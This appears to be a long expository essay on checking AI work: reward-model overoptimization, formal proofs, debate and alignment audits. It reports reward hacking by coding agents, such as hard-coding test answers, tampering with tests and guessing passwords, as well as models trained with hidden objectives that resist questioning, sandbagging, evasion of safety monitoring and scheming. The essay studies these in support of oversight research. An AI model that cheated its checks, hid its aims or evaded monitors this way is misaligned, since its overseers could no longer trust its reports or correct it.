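"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used one large reward model in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive, and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. Smaller reward models were trained on the large model's preferences. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a smaller reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the large model scored that answer.

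As n increased, true quality first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the improvement in true quality, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for the best of n answers equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Quality peaks when d is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the improvement is gone.

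Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. Since d grows slowly, using sixty times as many answers increased it by only about 30%. When they used reinforcement learning to train the language model for a high score, true quality also rose and then fell, but along a different curve.

Random errors alone would not necessarily make quality fall. If each score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a developer who picked the highest-scoring answer would partly be selecting for luck. True quality would rise more slowly than the score, but on average it would keep rising. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must cause the fall. One possibility is that the reward model gives very high scores to certain kinds of bad answer, which a larger search is more likely to select.

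*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) shows this in a small experiment with four-instruction programs. One checker ran each program and measured how often its output was right. The other was a simple learned model that looked only at the program's length and which instructions and pairs of instructions it contained. A single candidate was right on about 8% of test inputs on average. When the checker that ran the programs picked the best of 2,048 candidates, its choice was right on 83%. The learned checker's choices improved up to about 512 candidates, but with 2,048 they were right on only 10%.

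In a larger version of the experiment, the quality of the learned checker's choices levelled off instead of collapsing. The researchers also tested AI judges on ordinary programming tasks. Asking a model to write answers that would persuade a judge to give a higher score didn't work. But when the researchers picked the answers the judge scored highest from a set of honest ones, some had scores far above their real quality. A search can therefore exploit a checker's mistakes even if no model is trying to deceive it.

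More training data makes a reward model harder to exploit, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. If K is already larger than ln M, further optimisation brings no improvement and may do harm. To double the improvement at that point, the developer would need to raise M to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

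### Why training differs from sampling

Training a model to pass a check makes the kinds of answers that pass more common, including those that exploit a weakness in the checker. When a developer only samples from a model, its thousandth answer is no more likely to exploit such a weakness than its first.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and its answers go to the checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose also that 1% of the model's answers use a loophole that always gets a wrong answer accepted. In a simplified form of training, each round scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to how often that kind passes.

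| Rounds of training | Answers that pass | Answers that are right | Answers that use the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 94% | 5% |
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 8% |
| 60 | 98% | 48% | 52% |
| 100 | 99% | 11% | 89% |

Training works very well at first because it removes the ordinary mistakes that the checker catches. Answers that exploit the loophole then slowly replace right answers, because they pass every time and right answers pass only 95% of the time. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress throughout.

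The checker is the same in every round, but its false accept rate rises from 5% to almost 100% because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are of the one kind it cannot catch. A false accept rate measured on an untrained model's answers can therefore be far too low for the trained model.

Real training is less predictable than this. A model may find the loophole early or never find it, and it can also learn to solve problems it could not solve before. If the checker accepted every right answer, the loophole in this example would never account for more than about 5% of answers.

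Reddy M and Karmakar observed a similar pattern when they trained a language model to write programs that a fixed reward model scored highly. The scores rose while the programs' measured performance fell by 90%. Gao and colleagues, however, found that training with reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than sampling n answers and picking the best.

### Gaming the tests

AI models that write code sometimes find such loopholes in the tests that check their work. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents write programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, or interfere with the tests. Some do this even after being told not to.

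These cases are hard to count in ordinary work because a program that passes may be a legitimate solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes coding tasks so that no legitimate solution can pass, which makes every pass a known false accept. Leading models cheated often on these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

The trend has not continued in every newer model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems in 2026. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the results, reports that the model cheated in 37.5% of cases, and in 20% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45% and 37.5%, respectively. The instructions reduced cheating in both models but did not eliminate it. These rates don't measure how often the models cheat on problems they could solve honestly.

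Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports how often models cheated during training. In a large group of coding tasks, earlier Claude models earned a reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 0.06%. An AI judge flagged attempts to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model. The low rates of successful cheating are encouraging, but they leave out any cheating the judge missed, and even 0.06% amounts to 600 rewarded cheats per million episodes.

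Some computer-use training tasks showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing common passwords. Anthropic later tested Claude models on tasks without this flaw, and every one guessed passwords whenever it met a login screen. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use tasks and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible.

A model that learns to cheat in training may do worse things elsewhere. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model that Anthropic researchers trained on 80 sets of tasks they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring.

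### Ways to protect the check

**Hidden tests.** A developer can keep some tests out of training and use them only to evaluate the result. Stroebl and colleagues would have missed the false accepts they found if they had evaluated the solutions with the same tests they used to choose them.

Hidden tests lose some of their value each time a developer acts on the result. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing them. If the developer retrains and retests after every failure, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad models will pass. Models may also suspect that hidden tests exist. Early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the longer coding episodes, although the instructions had not said there was one.

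Reddy M and Karmakar repeated their training experiment but kept updating the reward model with results from programs they ran. The trained model's programs then performed six times as well as those of the model trained with a fixed reward model. Updating the reward model with an AI judge's verdicts worked less well. In their smaller experiments, labelling programs that the current checker rated highly was about ten times as efficient as labelling random ones, because those programs were more likely to expose the checker's mistakes.

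This method requires someone to find out which answers are right. That is easy for a short program, but it may be impossible at the time for a long-term plan or a piece of safety research. A new checker may also miss the same problems as the old one. Before training, Anthropic tested its computer tasks for loopholes using older models, which failed to find some of the tricks that Mythos 5.1 later used. Giving the weaker models much more computing time and better instructions helped them find more.

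**Limits on attempts.** If a checker accepts one in every 1,000 wrong answers, limiting a model to ten attempts per question keeps the chance of accepting a wrong answer to any one question to about 1%. But if the model submits ten wrong answers to each of 1,000 questions, the checker will accept about ten of them. The developer therefore has to count attempts across the whole system, including those by other copies of the model.

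In training, the equivalent is to stop early or to limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the best quality the model could reach. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests how the limit should grow with the amount of training data. But to know exactly when to stop, a developer needs a measure of true quality that doesn't come from the checker.

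Some checkers never accept a wrong answer within a stated scope, so a model can be allowed unlimited attempts. If the checker rejects a correct answer, the only harm is delay, because the model can try again. For example, running a program on 1,000 listed inputs can establish with certainty what it does on those inputs, and a proof checker can sometimes establish what it will do on all possible inputs.

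The developer still has to state the right requirement. Suppose she asks for a program that sorts a list, but checks only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. She could also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but she has to think of it, and a model may learn to exploit the omission during training before she notices it.

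## How far can proofs and opposing arguments turn a search into a check?

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to read it. But mathematicians and programmers certified the proof as correct the next day, because computers could check all of it and people needed to read only about twenty lines.

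### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge made the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean theorem consists of a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step of the proof follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results.

Suppose the statement is that the square of every even number n is divisible by 4. The first step uses the definition of an even number to write n as 2k, where k is a whole number. The second step squares this to get 4k², and the third is that 4k² is divisible by 4. If the second step had given 2k² instead, the kernel would have rejected it.

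This proof is a witness for a universal claim, since its three steps cover infinitely many even numbers. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Unlimited attempts at a proof are safe only if the kernel never accepts an invalid one, and Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that let it accept one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog about computer-checked mathematics, lists four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

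### Checking the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another and is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at every negative even number. The hypothesis is that every other number where it equals zero has a real part of ½.

The first of the four questions is whether the formal statement expresses this. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it before the proof existed. The second is whether the code compiles, and dozens of people confirmed that it does. The third is whether the code proves that statement rather than a similar one, and two independent tools found an exact match.

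The last question is whether the proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, including two that come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one. They read an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something malicious. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80.

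No program can answer the first question, because the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it is not in a computer's language. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each clause of the statement excludes. One clause excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Lean's zeta function equals about −0.977 at 1.

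*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes work that includes the formal statement. Loeffler's first version did not exclude the number 1, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Lean's value for the zeta function at 1 had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is not 0, so the clause added to exclude 1 makes no difference, but someone had to notice the question and settle it.

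Twenty lines is short for a statement of this importance. In another recent project, the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully. To confirm that the statement is right, someone must search all of those lines for mistakes.

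Xena presents the proof itself as the strongest evidence that this statement is right. A wrong definition will often make a theorem false, and a false theorem has no valid proof. The blog's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If an author forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0, the resulting statement fails when a, b and c are all 0, so nobody could prove it.

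A mistake that makes a statement too weak is harder to notice. If the author accidentally stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, the kernel would still accept a proof of the weaker statement. An overseer reading a statement should therefore look hardest for exceptions and conditions that make it easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but those three did not.

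This is only weak statistical evidence that the code protects against errors. If OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts at random, all three would have lacked code about 17% of the time. A better reason to expect protection is that Lean's kernel would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, though only if the code includes that step.

Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the conjecture. A reader who saw that the paper's code passed the kernel could still easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

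Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They also noted that 14 other manuscripts had needed repairs, which they considered normal for new mathematics. A month later, Xena reported that many of the papers had still not been through all four tests, but that there was no reason to expect any to fail.

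### What a proof about software covers

Properties of programs can be proved too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal property, and Claude tried to prove that the property held for every input up to a fixed size.

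EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee. The right-hand column below lists what the guarantee does not cover.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion tests for |
| Program | 239 test programs built from the libraries | Parts of the libraries that those programs never use |
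| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Machine | One thread and a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, several threads at once, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

Within those terms, the guarantee is far stronger than any amount of testing. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, and each proof covers all of them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The checker, Rocq, does the same job as Lean's kernel.

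The guarantee still leaves out most of what a user wants from a library. For example, an image decoder that never crashed would satisfy it even if it turned every photograph into a grey square. Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove anything about them, so those proofs apply only to the repaired versions. For some programs it found no proof, and an overseer can't tell from that whether the program has a bug or the proof is just hard to find.

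### The cost of a specification

John Wentworth objected to Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, and he also doubted that formal proofs would help a customer who outsources part of an app. To verify the contractor's code, the customer would have to write a specification, an exact description of what the code should do. Wentworth expected this to take at least as much work as writing the code, and he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to write it down. He would also expect security experts to be very suspicious of the assumptions behind any proof.

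Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this work because "does not crash" means much the same for every program, and because other people had already written the tests. An overseer can ask for a few properties of this kind without knowing what a program is for. Wentworth's objection applies when she wants to know whether the program does its job.

AI has made proofs take much less work, so the specification is now a larger share of the total. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project to formalise the results of a research paper, which took people one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the usual ten. They spent most of that time on statements and definitions, which they had to review over dozens of rounds. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, likewise argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications.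 Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with such work, but Succinct's experience supports their claim.

People can get a specification wrong even when they are only copying a published standard. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which gives one side of a public dispute with the cryptography company Cryspen, examined Cryspen's code for ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. It reports that the formal specification had computed a different function from the standard since the first version in August 2024. Cryspen had set its proof tool to assume that the program matched the specification, so nothing exposed the difference.

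If Cryspen had attempted that proof and the program followed the standard, the attempt would have failed and probably led someone to the mistake in the specification. But if the program had contained the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded. This could easily happen when one AI model writes both the program and the specification from the same misreading of a request.

### Debate

Many claims an overseer has to judge are in ordinary language and have no formal version. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018) proposed a method for such claims in *AI Safety via Debate*. One AI model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides which model is right. The attacker points to the weakest step in the argument, and the defender breaks that step into smaller ones. They continue until their disagreement is small enough for the judge to check.

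Suppose a defender says that a computation of a million steps ends with the number 7. The judge can check any one step but does not have time for a million. The defender first has to say what the computer's memory contained after 500,000 steps, and the attacker says which half contains a mistake. The defender then describes the memory halfway through that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

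If the answer is wrong, then at every stage at least one half must contain a mistake, and an attacker who knows the true contents of the memory can always find such a half. If the answer is right and the defender describes the memory correctly, the attacker will end up at a correct step whichever halves they choose. The judge only has to check that final step, because the attacker has already done the searching.

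Irving and his co-authors proved that, in theory, a judge who works in polynomial time can settle questions in NP with a witness from a single model, and any question in PSPACE with two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and is probably much larger.

Opposing arguments can also help a judge check universal claims, such as the claim that the dormitory puzzle has no solution. If a valid selection exists, a perfect attacker will find it and show it to the judge, so if the attacker has nothing to show, the claim must be true. A real model might miss a valid selection, so its failure to find one doesn't prove the claim.

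### When nobody can find the flaw

An attacker may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post on debate. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes that nobody can find. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest defender says that it is prime and divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, claiming for each range that it contains no factor.

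Exactly one of these claims is false, but the honest attacker does not know which and has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it. The defender doesn't know either, and didn't need to know to make the argument. To the judge, this debate looks the same as one about a number that really is prime, where the attacker cannot find a false claim because there is none. Here the judge could run the quick test herself, but for many questions she would have none.

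Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their protocol no longer requires the attacker to find the flaw:

1. One model, the prover, breaks the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks out an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low.
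4. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can beat these estimates only if it knows something about where the factor is, and it knows no more than the estimator. But 1,000 ranges with a 0.1% chance each add up to one expected factor, so the estimates don't support the claim that the number is prime.

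The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this kind of debate with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided the right answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The judge must also be reliable about the small claims at the end, and training has to produce models that play the game well.

A conclusion that rests on several separate pieces of evidence can be stable, because a little more doubt about each piece changes little. A long mathematical proof is unstable if every step is essential. Suppose an estimator gives each of 1,000 true steps a 99.9% probability of being right. If the steps are treated as independent, these estimates imply only a 37% chance that all of them are right, even though each estimate is nearly correct. Lean avoids this problem because its kernel checks every step instead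 of selecting one to check.

### Experiments with debate

Irving and his co-authors tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was given only a few pixels of each picture, which two debaters took turns choosing. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later experiments used questions about long stories that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate the answers. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters.

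| Judge | No debate | After a debate between models |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

These are large gains, but the experiments favored debate because the debaters could quote the story and the software marked which quotations were genuine. A genuine quotation is evidence that the judge can trust without reading the story, and most arguments do not come with such evidence. The judges' main handicap was also that they had not seen the text, which a few well-chosen quotations can largely correct.

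Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate did better than a single adviser on all of them. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was less capable. An overseer of a very capable system is more likely to be in the second position. All these experiments used models that are now old, and stronger ones could be better at exposing a flaw or at hiding it.

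### Claims precise enough to be wrong

Neither a proof nor a debate can settle a claim if nobody can say what would make it false. Wentworth gives the example of shopping for a fridge. Suppose an AI system gives him a mathematical proof that one fridge is best for him, according to his own long-term values. A checker could confirm every step, but he would still not know whether to buy the fridge, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them.

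A participant in the same discussion pointed out that more computing power would not help with the fridge, because nobody has described a calculation that would give the answer, even a hopelessly slow one. The dormitory puzzle, by contrast, is hard because there are too many selections to try, though anyone can say what makes a selection valid.

A debate can begin with a vaguer claim than Lean would accept, since the attacker can demand that the defender be more specific. "This is the best fridge for you" might become "it uses less than 200 kilowatt-hours a year" and "it is quiet enough for a studio flat". The buyer can look up the first claim, and can settle the second once she decides how many decibels she will tolerate. But she may not have thought to ask whether anyone nearby can repair the fridge.

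## Can the search for unknown misbehaviour be replaced by checks?

A developer can test whether a model flatters its users by giving it 200 bad poems and counting how many it praises. She is checking one claim, that the model flatters users on this test. If she asks instead whether anything is wrong with the model, she has to search, and she has no test to run until someone thinks of a possible fault.

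The poetry test could even miss flattery. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. The model could pass the test unless one of the poets claimed to work at Anthropic.

Alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developers intend, and developers call a search for hidden or unintended behaviour an alignment audit. To replace these audits entirely with checks, they would need a complete list of the ways a model could misbehave.

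### A game with a hidden objective

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need a model with a flaw that they know about and the auditors don't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and to keep this aim secret.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on the same invented documents, which described 52 biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film, encourage the user to vote or put a country's population in brackets. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and finally to resist questions about its motives. The model also exploited the five biases they had left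 out of the second step, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Four teams are too few to show how much the extra access helped, but the replication also suggests that conversation alone is a weak method. Once its training was complete, the rebuilt model almost never revealed its objective, even to an AI questioner that already knew it.

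An auditor who knows about the biases could test for them without asking about motives. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues wrote 100 suitable prompts for each bias they tested and had an AI judge count the answers that exploited it. An auditor who doesn't know about the biases may notice an odd reminder to vote, but has little reason to connect it with an unnecessary film recommendation.

### When the auditor knows what to look for

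People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built three AI agents that can audit models repeatedly (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Only one knew which behaviour to look for.

| The agent's task | Did it know the flaw? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build a test for a given behaviour | Yes | In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behaviour from models without it |
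| Find the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model | No | Successful in 13% of runs, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Hold hundreds of conversations with a model and bring out anything worrying | No | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, with a person reviewing the conversations |

The agents had different jobs and faced different models, and the model in the middle row had learned to conceal its objective, so knowing the flaw can't explain the whole difference. But the agent investigating that model often fixated on an early guess, which can't happen to an agent that knows the flaw from the start.

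*AuditBench* allows a closer comparison because the researchers tested the same models both by checking for a known behaviour and by searching for an unknown one. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

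An AI investigator that did not know the behaviours then questioned each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%.

The investigator had some advantages over a real auditor, since it was told that each model had a planted behaviour and needed only one right guess in ten. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger model would probably do better.

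Sometimes the investigator had good evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that examines a model's internal activity drew attention to the input and output formats of competition problems, which was a strong clue. The investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and did not look for cheating on tests. *AuditBench* concludes that it is easy to verify whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to find the right hypothesis among so many.

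An overseer who knows what flaw to look for also needs a test that reveals it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors knew that some of five models might be hiding their abilities, but they classified only one model correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies less on the auditor's imagination. The method gives a model further training that changes only a limited set of its parameters. This can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor does not know what triggers them. For example, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. The researchers' test prompts showed no sign of this before the extra training, and otherwise only a very large search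 had found prompts that triggered it. The researchers have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

### Ten failures with a score

Once someone has named a failure and found a way to score it, AI agents can do much of the work of fixing it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in an Anthropic research programme on ten well-known failures.

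For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that had the problem and three to five benchmarks that measured it. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on the model for about half an hour. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result that the method closed:

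(new result − original result) / (1 − original result)

A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 scored 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not do well by working only on the easiest benchmark.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the following results for the best method in each case.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
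|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
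| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of telling the truth | 26% |

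These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of typically 150 to 200 noisy results. But the improvements were real, since for all ten failures the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over, so the variety of checks mattered.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety research experience, who each had up to eight hours. The agents found a better method for each of the seven failures these people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the people, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their ideas. Much of a score's usefulness comes from making this possible, since an agent that learns within hours whether an idea worked can try a great many.

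Agents that work towards a score may also cheat. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. The monitor detected no cheating in the winning methods.

### What the audit added

The researchers then tested the winning methods with Petri, an AI auditor that invents scenarios and converses with a model. The newly trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every type of failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned to do well on the benchmarks.

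Petri's instructions specified which failure to look for, although Chen, Wen and Kirchner call this audit open-ended. For jailbreaks, Petri was instructed to invent a new disguise for a harmful request, and an AI judge scored the worst response from 1, a clear refusal, to 10. Petri was searching for new situations in which a known failure might appear, rather than for failures beyond the ten already known.

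The experiment also shows that passing a check can be weak evidence. To check for damage from the new training, the researchers tested only the models' mathematics, general knowledge and ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every winning method still passed, because the check had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that passing rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

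In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit did not measure what Anthropic's alignment training does about other failures, so the result does not show that Sonnet 5's work replaced most of that training.

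Chen, Wen and Kirchner list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could fail. Without a benchmark, the agents have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier ones. Another proposal is a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test, though someone would still have to find those examples.

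### Carlsmith's case for starting with what can be tested

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that developers should begin by automating the kinds of safety research that are easiest to evaluate. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it:

- **"Number go up".** The researcher only has to see whether a measurement improved, as in most of the August 2026 experiment.
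- **Normal science.** People judge whether an experiment was sound and what it shows. This takes judgement, but new experiments or mathematical proofs can correct mistakes.
- **Conceptual research.** People can only think about the question and argue. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and work on which dangers from AI to take seriously.

He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one of evaluating conceptual research, where experts can disagree for generations. Much alignment research is normal science, and he expects AI systems to be able to do it well because experiments on AI models are fast and researchers can repeat them as often as they like.

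Doing a lot of this experimental work could then make conceptual research easier to evaluate. Researchers could, for instance, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people notice them. If an oversight method worked in many such tests, people would have some reason to trust it on questions without a known answer.

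Planting mistakes resembles using decoy fingerprints to test examiners, and it has the same weakness, because researchers can plant only mistakes they can think of. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are hardest to run in the fields that most resemble conceptual alignment research, because there is less agreement about what counts as a right answer.

He also concedes that experiments alone cannot show that an AI system is safe. Someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one risk assessment, which is partly conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this conceptual work themselves to build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers, and those systems could then help with the rest.

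### The argument from the UK's AI Security Institute

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about the last step, the overall assessment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment that is disastrously wrong, even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

1. Before deploying a new AI system, its developers need to estimate how likely it is to be scheming, which means secretly and strategically pursuing an objective of its own.
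2. They cannot measure this directly, because they cannot safely give the system a chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
3. Somebody must judge how much each stand-in reveals about the real danger, and how much all the results prove together. These judgements have no clear criteria, and people make systematic mistakes in them.
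4. The assessment may therefore contain errors that no reviewer notices.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. In this case, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

It is easy to underestimate how hard it is to combine results from several studies. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not, then reads ten studies that are all reassuring. A harmless model would always get a reassuring result, while a scheming one would get it half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would get ten reassuring results once in 1,024 times, so the chance that this model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

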